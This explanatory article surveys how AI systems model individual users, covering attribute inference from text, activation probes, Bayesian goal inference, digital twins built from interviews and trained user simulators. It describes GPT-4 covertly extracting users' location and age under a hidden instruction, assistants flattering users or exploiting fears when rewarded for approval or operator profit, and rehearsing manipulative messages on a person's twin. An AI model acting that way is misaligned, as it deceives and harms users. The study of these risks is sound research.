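# AI systems trained to model individual people: how they learn goals, values and weaknesses, and the risk of manipulation

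## What it means for an AI to model a person

A user model is whatever an AI system holds about a person that lets it predict what that person wants, believes or will do. It can be a saved note that someone is vegetarian or a pattern of numbers inside a neural network. The person may have supplied it on purpose or may not know it exists. Systems mostly use it for personalisation, which means changing their answers based on what they know about the individual user. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), by Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, is about robots. It distinguishes personalisation from customisation, where the user picks the settings, and from adaptation, where the machine reacts to its surroundings without keeping a lasting model of any individual. The difference matters for control because people who pick a setting generally know that they picked it.

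Before today's chatbots, designers of dialogue systems learned about users by asking them directly or by building a separate component that extracted facts from the conversation and stored them, as Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández recount in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They infer a good deal about the writer without any such component, probably because the next line of a letter is easier to predict if the model can tell who is writing. Some developers now want to strengthen this ability deliberately. One of them, the company humans&, is trying to train an assistant on simulated people. Work of this kind relies on user simulators, which are models that play the person's side of a conversation to test or train an assistant, and often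 on personas, written descriptions of real or invented people for a model to act out.

### Where a user model can sit

The simplest way for a system to model a person is to store text about them. An assistant's memory or profile file contains sentences about the user, which the software adds to the model's input when a conversation starts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that this requires no change to the model itself, although a long history has to be summarized to fit, which loses information. One advantage of a stored file is that the person it describes could read, correct or delete it.

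A user model can also be stored in an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Developers can do this on purpose by training a small add-on set of weights for each user, commonly with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), or by learning an embedding, a list of numbers that represents one user's tastes. It can also happen unintentionally when the training text includes things that a person wrote or that others wrote about them. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) gave Claude the names and professions of famous people and asked about them. Claude recalled specific public work for 61–71% of them.

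A model of the user can also exist in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a particular conversation. These disappear afterwards, though the same conversation would produce them again. Nobody writes this user model down in readable form, so researchers need special tools to find it.

In practice the three work together. Claude Code, the coding tool of the AI company Anthropic, includes the e-mail address of the user's account in the model's input. The address is only a line of stored text, but if it belongs to somebody well known, the model's weights can supply more information about that person. Zhong and colleagues ran 280 identities through tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference. In one, the model chose an action in a dilemma and then stated how likely it was to really take it. When the user appeared to be a famous AI researcher, Claude's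 stated confidence fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it fell by 5 points. These shifts were small and did no obvious harm. They were also hard to detect from the model's written reasoning, which mentioned the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials, according to an automated grader.

### What ordinary text gives away

Most users are not famous, so the system has to work from what they type. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues, drew attention to how much language models can infer this way. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and asked nine models to guess eight attributes of each user, including age, income, place of birth and relationship status. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 85.5% right with its first guess and 95.2% within three. In one of the paper's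 illustrations, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the city is Melbourne, which is particularly associated with this traffic manoeuvre.

Two design choices somewhat inflate the models' scores. The researchers drew the comments from forums where personal details were likely to come up, and they wrote the correct answers themselves after reading the profiles. The score therefore measures agreement with careful human readers and covers only attributes that such readers could work out. Still, the models did the job at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Even after a commercial anonymising tool had removed places, names, dates and numbers, GPT-4 identified the commenter's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because dialect and local habits remained in the text.

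An assistant can also steer a conversation to get personal information. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a friendly public role and a hidden instruction to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. It talked to a simulated user that was instructed not to reveal any of this. Over 224 conversations, GPT-4 identified 59.2% of these attributes. Real people may be easier or harder to draw out than the simulator, but the researchers thought that testing on them would be unethical.

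More recent work has moved from forum posts to the kind of conversation in which people disclose most. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes per conversation from 240 synthetic chats. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. First-guess accuracy was above 90% for marital status but only 39.6% for how often the person received social or emotional support, rising to 81.1% with three guesses. This difference matters because a helper or a manipulator would be more interested in a person's loneliness than in their marital status.

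The personal information that users reveal to an assistant can accumulate over repeated conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that everyday chats with assistants routinely contain personal and sensitive content. Combined with other disclosures, this content may reveal things that users do not expect.

### Looking for the user model inside the network

A correct guess on request leaves open whether the model has any picture of the user when nobody asks for one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, went looking for it in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Their tool was the linear probe, a very simple classifier. It takes the activations at one point in the network as a list of 5,120 numbers, x, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes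 the sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here θ is the list of learned weights and σ is the squeezing function. The reasoning is that if a probe this simple can recover a user's age, the network must already have computed the age and represented it in a form that a weighted sum can extract. To get training data, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 role-play users with a given age, gender, education or social status. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the probes identified the attribute 94–98% of the time.

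They then pushed the activations along a probe's direction, and the answers changed. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After they moved its internal setting for the user to low social status, it said there were no direct flights. A user model can evidently alter what an assistant presents as fact, and the user would have no way to notice.

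The team also built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that displayed the probes' readings during a chat. With 19 real users, it was right 78% of the time after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education. A display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored higher, at roughly 86%, because all 19 participants had at least a college degree, nearly all fell into the dashboard's "adult" band, and 11 were women.

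A more damaging criticism is that the probes' accuracy can be roughly matched without a language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted the same attributes from the same synthetic conversations using only counts of short runs of words and letters. This method was 98% accurate for age, 92% for gender, 97% for education and 96% for social status, compared with 98%, 94%, 96% and 97% for the published probes. The counts worked well because the role-players had written the attribute into nearly every conversation. A probe's accuracy is informative only to the extent that it exceeds what the wording alone makes possible, and here that left room for only two to eight points of improvement. Garg concludes that the published accuracies "cannot establish a user model", but that they also do not show that the network lacks one.

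Later experiments avoid parts of this problem. Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote their conversations from templates, so they could separately control what users said about themselves and which stereotyped hobbies, foods or traits they mentioned. Three open models inferred gender and race from the stereotypes alone. All three also sometimes inferred a gender that contradicted what the user had said, for example when a user who had introduced himself as a man went on to discuss clothing design.

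In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract a model's own estimate of the user, whether or not it was accurate. They gave three open models real conversations, supplemented with adversarial prompts, and asked multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including mood, intent and trust in AI. They then compressed the activations from each conversation into 128 numbers, training the compression so that a second copy of the model, given those numbers instead of the conversation, would produce the same answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the numbers flipped 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size, but it also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. The edits affected behaviour outside the multiple-choice questions too, including how readily the model refused requests.

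In a side result, the researchers found that probes trained on users' explicit statements about themselves scored 0.99 (out of 1) on more such statements but only 0.43 on natural conversation. This suggests that much earlier work had detected what users said about themselves and mistaken it for an impression the model had formed. In another side result, the average of all the user representations decoded as a middle-income European man in a neutral mood. The models apparently start from that profile and adjust.

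*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) gives the most direct evidence connecting the internal signal with ordinary answers. The study compared conversations that differed only in a demographic cue. In five models, it found an internal signal whose strength tracked the change in recommendations, with correlations up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often better than an instruction to ignore demographics. Removing one cue's effect without changing the others worked only for some models and attributes. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues) also reports user-model directions in several open chatbots. The original conclusion has therefore held up better than the original evidence for it. Assistants form pictures of their users without being trained to, and those pictures affect what they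 recommend. It is much less clear how accurate the pictures are for real people.

### From behaviour to goals

Age and income are only rough guides to what somebody wants. For that, a system has to reason from what the person does, and the standard account of how to do so is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the action. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One multiplies the two terms for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

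Suppose a user asks an assistant for a third rewrite of a job application. The user may want to improve the text. Most people who submit an application for editing want this, so it gets a prior of 0.7, but they would usually be content after two rounds, so the likelihood of a third request is 0.2. The user may instead want reassurance. This goal has a prior of only 0.3, but anxious applicants tend to keep asking, so the likelihood is 0.8. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.14 for improvement and 0.24 for reassurance. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63, so reassurance is now the more likely goal despite its lower prior.

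If a fourth request came with the same likelihoods, the probability of reassurance would rise to 0.87. But this result depends on the likelihoods, which are assumptions about how people behave. Perhaps the second rewrite was poor, and anyone who cared about the text would ask again. Raising the likelihood of that request under "improve the text" from 0.2 to 0.5 makes improvement the more probable goal again, at 0.59. A system can therefore reason correctly from wrong assumptions and badly misread a person. The rule describes the answer a good predictor should reach, and doesn't imply that a language model carries out these multiplications.

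### The same estimate under different rewards

An estimate of someone's goal has no effect until the system selects an action, and training largely shapes how current assistants make that selection. In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs, and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Since people cannot score millions of outputs, developers usually collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a person will like an answer. They then train the assistant using those predictions as the reward. Gârbacea objects that a single reward model for everybody serves an average user who does not exist. For example, if 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like caveats, everyone gets blunt answers. This is an argument for giving the system a model of each individual.

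But what the system then does with that model depends on the reward. In the idealised case it picks the action a with the highest expected reward, which is the reward R under each goal, weighted by the probability of that goal:

choose a to maximise Σ P(goal | behaviour) × R(a, goal)

The job applicant example shows how much depends on R. The rewards in the table are invented. Each cell lists, in order, the reward if the user wants reassurance (probability 0.63), the reward if the user wants a better text (probability 0.37), and the expected value.

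| What the assistant does | Reward: user's considered interest | Reward: user's approval | Reward: someone else's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the letter and polishes it again | 0.2, 0.3 → 0.24 | 0.9, 0.6 → **0.79** | 0.1, 0.1 → 0.10 |
| Calls it ready, fixes one weak sentence, suggests sending it | 0.8, 0.6 → **0.73** | 0.6, 0.7 → 0.64 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Hints that it may still fail and offers a paid review | 0, 0.3 → 0.11 | 0.3, 0.4 → 0.34 | 0.7, 0.2 → **0.52** |

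The estimate of the person is the same in every column, but the assistant's action changes with the reward. If the reward is what the applicant would endorse on reflection, the assistant tells them to send the letter. If it is approval, the assistant praises and polishes the letter for as long as they like. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. If the reward is revenue for the operator (the business that deploys the model in its own product and writes its instructions), the assistant exploits the applicant's fear.

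The risk of manipulation depends on how well the system knows the user as well as on its reward. Before the third request, when reassurance stood at 0.3, the honest verdict had an expected value of 0.66 in the first column, and the frightening hint had 0.35 in the third. The update raised these to 0.73 and 0.52, so better knowledge made the helper somewhat more helpful and the exploiter much more effective. These numbers are invented, but there is a general reason to expect a similar pattern. The forum essay *Language Models Model Us* observes that a deceiver has to keep track of what the listener will find believable, so a strong model of the listener helps with deception. The danger is greatest with a vulnerable user, a person whose distress, need, age or circumstances make a given form of influence more likely to work or to harm.

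Real training does not follow the formula exactly. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards reward but does not make it a perfect maximiser, and developers can mix several rewards. The columns also differ in how quickly they can be measured. A company can count approvals and sales the same day, whereas the applicant's considered interest may take months to become clear, and perhaps no one will check.

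### Persuasion, over-persuasion and manipulation

A system can influence a user without abusing what it knows about them. A woman who wants her brother to bring his children by train instead of driving might show him the fares and journey times. This is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons or appeals they can examine. If she instead sends him every report of a crash on the motorway he would use, all of them true, until he thinks the drive is reckless, she is over-persuading him. She has moved him further than the evidence warrants without saying anything false. If she knows that he dreads being a bad father and remarks that only careless parents drive in winter, she is manipulating him, because the remark works by bypassing his judgement, in this case by exploiting a fear.

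*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, uses a similar scheme, in which "persuasion" covers all influence on belief or behaviour and manipulation is its harmful part. It also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts the person's capacity to deliberate, but it does outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The brother, for example, may be better off on the train. The experiments measured both process and outcome, and how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds.

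Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. An influential version of the first defines manipulation as hidden influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines it as influencing people "without their full awareness or understanding". Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for these definitions because the person being pressured knows what is happening.

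The philosophy paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises the trickery account, on which a manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. On this account, the sister's guilt trip is manipulation if she considers his guilt unwarranted and stirs it up anyway, but the same words may be honest criticism if she sincerely thinks that winter driving is negligent. The account is harder to apply to software because it depends on what the manipulator thinks, and it is far from obvious that a model whose training rewarded a frightening hint thinks anything about whether the fear is warranted. Legal definitions, such as the one in the EU AI Act, depend more on the harm done.

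The most disputed cases of manipulation involve framing. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to put it one way or the other, so some writers conclude that picking the more effective wording cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train who cannot avoid bumping into people, but is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. An AI assistant must also choose some wording for every sentence. With a user model, it can choose the wording that will work on a particular person, and by the same argument, having to choose some wording does not excuse that choice.

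## Simulating particular people from interviews: the 1,052 generative agents and Simile

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults and built a "generative agent" of each one, a language model instructed to answer as that person would. Their aim was to copy particular people, whereas an ordinary assistant forms its model of the user while doing other tasks.

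### From an interview to an agent

A recruitment firm found the participants, using quotas so that the group roughly matched the adult population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. It read out 99 scripted questions, and GPT-4o decided after each answer whether to move on or ask a follow-up. Each interview included about 82 follow-ups, and the average participant said roughly 6,500 words.

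The researchers took the interview script from the American Voices Project, an existing study, so that they could not choose questions to suit their later tests. The interviewer began by asking for the story of the participant's life, then went through family, work, health, politics, race, religion and money. Some questions were about the participant's weak points, including a time in the past year when they struggled emotionally, whether they drank to cope, what debts they were paying off, and how they would find $400 in an emergency. The last two questions were about what they hoped for and what they valued most.

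Turning a transcript into an agent required no training. The researchers put the whole transcript into GPT-4o's input and asked it to predict the participant's answers. They also added "expert reflections", for which GPT-4o read the transcript four times, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 observations each time. In the psychologist role, it inferred one man's strong desire for independence from his annoyance at his overprotective mother and his enjoyment of travelling for work. For each test question, the model chose the most relevant expert and received that expert's notes along with the transcript. It then described who might pick each option, considered why this participant might, and gave an answer. The researchers later rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, and dropped the reflections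 because they made no difference.

After the interview, the participants answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also took part in five experiments and played five economic games for real money. In one, the dictator game, they decided how to split $5 with another participant. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The agents completed the same surveys, experiments and games.

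### What the 85% figure means

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an announcement from the university's institute for human-centred AI, the agents matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency

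Suppose a woman answers 150 questions and gives the same answer to 120 of them two weeks later. Her consistency is 80%. If her agent matches 102 of her original answers, its accuracy is 68%, which is 0.85 of her own consistency (68 ÷ 80). The agent still gets 48 questions wrong, nearly a third.

Dividing by the person's own consistency is meant to avoid penalising an agent for missing answers that the person doesn't stick to. But an agent can score above 1, so a score of 1 does not mean perfect prediction. Suppose a man says yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two of his answers will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. An agent that always says yes will match him 80% of the time, for a normalised score of 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. The measure therefore inflates agents' scores on questions where people waver.

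Park and colleagues have since removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words. On the remaining 150, agents built from different information matched the following shares of people's answers, with normalised accuracy in brackets:

| What the agent received | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
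| A short self-description | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| The interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| The interview and other survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

Participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would match 59.3% of the time, or about 0.75 after dividing by the same consistency. Someone who knows nothing about the individual could therefore reach most of the headline figure. Demographics add almost nothing to this baseline with the newer model, and the GPT-4o agents that had only demographics did worse than the baseline. But with Opus 5.5, the interview closes half the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency.

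Some of that gain comes from agents finding the answers in the interview transcripts. For 200 participants, a language model judged that the transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of the survey questions and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. One participant mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, which strongly suggests that they have no supervisor at work. But the interview-based agents also beat the demographic ones by 5 points on questions that the transcript did not clearly answer, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

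When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview, the agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The agents did much worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based agents missed people's choices by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.27 for the demographic agents and 0.28 for guessing the average choice every time. The participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between the two sessions. Stanford HAI reports a "66% correlation" for the agents on the games, but that number is also normalised, and the underlying correlation compares one person's five choices with the agent's five. An agent can therefore score well just by knowing which games tend to draw larger sums from everybody. Within any single game, the correlation between what the Opus 5.5 agents gave and what the people they modelled gave was only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between the participants'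 two sessions.

### Why the digital-twin studies look so different

Other researchers call such an agent a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and Gui, 2025) provides the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions so that others can build and test twins. In early tests, twins had a relative accuracy of 88% on questions held back from them, a result similar to Stanford's.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Versions given only demographics scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance,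 and versions given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, against 0.15 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

The teams disagree partly because they correlate different things. Stanford's original analysis correlated answers across questions within one person, as it did for the games. Most people trust scientists more than Congress, so an agent that reproduces only this general pattern will match the rise and fall of almost anybody's answers. But it can't predict who trusts Congress more than their neighbours do, which Peng and colleagues' measure requires.

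This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Park and colleagues now report correlations across people too, and their interview-based agents reach 0.57 on the survey's graded questions. Their method tends to give higher values than the ordinary correlation, but probably not nearly three times higher.

How closely the test matches the material about the person seems to matter more. The Stanford interviewer asked about family, work, religion and politics, and so does the General Social Survey. Peng and colleagues deliberately put people in new situations. When the Stanford agents played the money games, which their interviews barely touched on, their correlation across people dropped below that of the twins. So both results can hold: a long interview helps a model predict a person's opinions on the subjects it covers, but helps much less in predicting what the person will do in unfamiliar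 situations.

There is also evidence that twins can be more than stereotypes under good conditions. Park and colleagues compared their agents with a blank agent that had no information about anyone. Agents built from demographic data agreed with the blank agent 75% of the time and with the person they modeled only 61% of the time. Agents built from both interviews and survey answers agreed with the blank agent 64% of the time and with the person they modeled 73% of the time.

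### Simile

Three of the Stanford researchers, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards, so the newer results come from people with a financial stake in the method.

Peng and colleagues mention a $100 million funding round for Simile. Latent Space's *Simulation*, a podcast interview with Simile's chief executive, Park, refers to a later "$2B Series B" in 2026, with Greenoaks and Index Ventures among the investors. The $2 billion may be the company's valuation rather than the sum it raised. The podcast's hosts name the pharmacy chain CVS as a client and give an accuracy of 85–99% against human focus groups. They don't explain how this range was calculated, so it is hard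 to compare with the academic figures.

A client typically starts by naming a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits and pays such people, with their consent, and builds models of them. The client can then ask the models survey questions, try out product ideas on them, or run A/B tests, which compare responses to two versions of something.

Park describes three kinds of data. Interviews supply personal details, including childhood memories, trauma and first love. Transaction records and data scraped from the web show what people do. The third kind, which Park thinks may be the most important, comes from randomised experiments with real stakes, such as an online shop that delivers whatever participants buy. Simile uses data like this both to write prompts and to adjust its models' weights. This is a sensible response to the failure on the economic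 games, since people's accounts of themselves did not predict how they would handle money.

The experiments also show what changes a person's behaviour. Park says most decision-makers are less interested in a forecast than in an answer to the question "how can we shape the future?" The company eventually aims to simulate all 8 billion people on Earth. Park also thinks this technology must come before good personal assistants, because an assistant without a model of its user might order a Hawaiian pizza for someone who hates pineapple.

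The academic results are a somewhat awkward fit for the current business, because clients mostly ask about populations, while the interviews mainly improve predictions about individuals. For questions already asked in the public 2022 General Social Survey, the survey's results were closer to the participants' overall answers than any set of agents was. The value of simulations would therefore depend on how well they perform on new questions.

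### Populations with few or no real people behind them

A client that only wants to know how groups will respond may not need interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual training records. On survey questions held back from the system, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for using the national result and 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. But on entirely new questions, prompting Claude with a few examples was more accurate than the specialised system.

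In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive, each described by up to 1,290 attributes such as age, English proficiency and tolerance for risk. A program generates most of them by sampling plausible combinations of attributes, so it won't create, for example, a native English speaker who knows no English. A company can have a sample of these personas test a chatbot, or ask them whether they would still buy a six-pack of soda after a $2 price rise.

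In a check of 400 trials, the simulated users followed their assigned traits 91.5% of the time. This shows that the model can act out a description, but not that a real person who fits the description would act the same way.

Most of the 8.3 billion personas don't correspond to a real person, but some do. Of the roughly one million that Li and colleagues released, 599,847 derive from real people's Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews, survey answers and similar material. The team removed names and contact details, but Staab and colleagues found with Reddit comments that text without obvious identifiers can still contain enough for a language model to infer personal details. The details in a Wikipedia biography are also almost always distinctive.

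### Consent to being simulated

The Stanford participants understood what they were agreeing to as well as anyone could. The researchers spent over six months working out the terms with the university's ethics board. They told participants that the team would build models to simulate how each person might behave, that other academics might use these models, and that full anonymity was hard to achieve. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the team will honour requests to delete data.

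The consent form also warned that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time". The same 2024 transcripts gave 65.6% accuracy with GPT-4o and later 69.4% with Opus 5.5, though the participants had added nothing. Anyone who agrees to be simulated today is, in effect, also agreeing to whatever later models can infer from the same transcript. The researchers promised to tell participants about changes that affect their privacy, but this helps only if participants read the message and act on it.

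The interviewer asked about partners, children and housemates, relatives' health, and the arrests of loved ones. A simulation of one person therefore contains a fair amount of information about several others who did not consent.

### Rehearsing a message on its target's twin

A twin lets others practise on a person without that person's knowledge. A fundraiser or a fraudster could write a thousand versions of an appeal, test them all on the twin and send the real person only the one that worked best. The target would never see the failed versions, which often put people on their guard. A doctor could use the same procedure to find an explanation that does not frighten a patient. The uses Park describes for Simile involve testing on groups, but the technique would be the same for one person.

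Judging by the economic games, today's agents would probably not predict very well whether someone will hand over money. In the five experiments, the interview-based Opus 5.5 agents also overstated the effects by a median factor of 5.2. They were much better at telling large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real effect sizes. Five experiments are very few, and they measured average effects on groups. Still, someone choosing between messages needs only a rough ranking, and simulated attempts cost almost nothing.

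The agents may also be best at predicting traits that would help a manipulator. Of the five personality traits, the interview-based GPT-4o agents predicted neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, most accurately. The correlation across people was 0.68, compared with 0.35 for agreeableness. The transcripts stated or implied the answers to 84% of the neuroticism questions, but only 29% of those about openness. A manipulator looking for a fear to exploit would find an accurate prediction of neuroticism more useful than one of someone's views on highway spending. These results don't measure how much tailoring a message to a person's traits adds to its effect on real people.

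### Confident errors about minorities

A twin can also harm people by getting them wrong. If a city council tests a policy on simulated residents, the agents will sound more certain than the residents are. When Park and colleagues ran the interview-based Opus 5.5 agents twice, the agents repeated 96% of their survey answers, while the same participants repeated 80%. Answers also varied less between agents than between people. This is likely to distort unusual opinions most, and the council couldn't detect the distortion from the output.

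In the Stanford HAI announcement, Park says that interviews make language models less likely to fall back on generalisations about race. The later results are mixed. With GPT-4o, interviews reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups from 14 points to 8.6, and slightly narrowed the gap between racial groups. With Opus 5.5, interviews made no clear difference to the political gap, and the racial gap was 1.8 points wider than with demographics alone. These racial gaps are small, at most 3.6 points, but Peng and colleagues list stereotyping and uneven accuracy across groups among the main distortions in their twins.

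There is hardly any evidence of how well or badly the agents represent people from the smallest groups. The Stanford sample included about five Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. Only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and every interview was in English. An average over 1,052 people provides very little evidence of how an agent would represent someone from a group that the study barely reached.

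### The limits the researchers propose

Park compares an agent to genomic data and argues that it should belong to the person it portrays. Stanford HAI describes the restrictions the team based on this view. Researchers must apply for access and give assurances about privacy. An audit log records every use of an agent so the person it portrays can see what it has done, and anyone can have their agent removed everywhere it is running. The team has not released the interviews or the agents to the public. Stanford holds the data, and the consent terms rule out commercial use, so Simile has to recruit its own participants.

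These are good rules, and the audit log would let someone discover that a stranger had been rehearsing on their twin. But the rules protect only the 1,052 people whose data a careful custodian holds. The researchers have published the code for the AI interviewer and the simulations, and they invite others to use it with their own data. A fifth of an interview worked nearly as well as the whole, so a long chat history or a few years of e-mail might well be enough to build a twin. Someone who built one from a former partner's messages would not have to apply for access and would have no reason to keep a log.

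## Training models to imitate users: UserLM, HumanLM and Turing rewards

Park and colleagues' interview-based agents work reasonably well for surveys, where they pick from a few fixed options. In a conversation, a simulated user also has to decide what to ask for, how much to explain and when to stop, and AI assistants do these things quite differently from people. Several research groups and the company humans&, with its simulator Persimmon, have therefore trained models specifically to play the user.

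### Why an assistant makes a poor user

Developers train assistants to be clear, thorough and agreeable, and assistants mostly stay that way when told to play a customer or a student. *AutoSim* (2026) compared real and simulated users of a conversational search tool. The simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for the real users, and their queries almost never retrieved the passages that real users' queries did.

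Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied the problem in customer service. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests while a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 models. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The models also tended to give every name, e-mail address and order number at the start. When the conversation went badly, the models politely tried something else, whereas people complained.

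This makes the agent's job easier. The same agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated customers also gave the agent higher ratings. GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness higher than human customers did, by 55% of the rating scale. Training an assistant on customers like these prepares it for people who know what they want, say so in full and are easily pleased.

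Prompting the model to write less like an assistant helps only a little. *AutoSim* tried a terse instruction, repeated automatic revisions of the prompt, and examples of real messages. With each method, a classifier still scored at least 0.85 at telling real sessions from simulated ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing the model's weights closed the remaining gap.

### UserLM: predicting the other half of the chat

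Developers normally train a model on the assistant's side of a chat log. They give it the conversation up to some point and adjust its weights to make the assistant's next reply more probable. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to predict what the user would type next. They trained it on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and added an end-of-conversation marker so the model could learn when users end a conversation.

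A simulator that types whatever a user might plausibly type can't be directed to pursue a particular task. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted and gave the summary to the model during training. They kept the summaries vague because a simulator that receives every detail repeats them. They also started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained as an assistant, and this gave better results than starting from the assistant version.

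They first measured how well the resulting model, UserLM-8b, predicted real users' words. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | everything before it))

N is the number of words or, more exactly, word fragments. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words. On a separate set of chats, UserLM-8b scored 7.4, while the best model from outside the project scored 20.8.

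Six further tests looked at behaviour:

| Test | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the chat when the real user did (0–100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI-text detector's confidence that a human wrote it | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
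| Sticking to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the test of staying in role, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually left the user role and tried to answer. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role about 80% of the time, one of several signs that a better assistant can be worse at simulating users.

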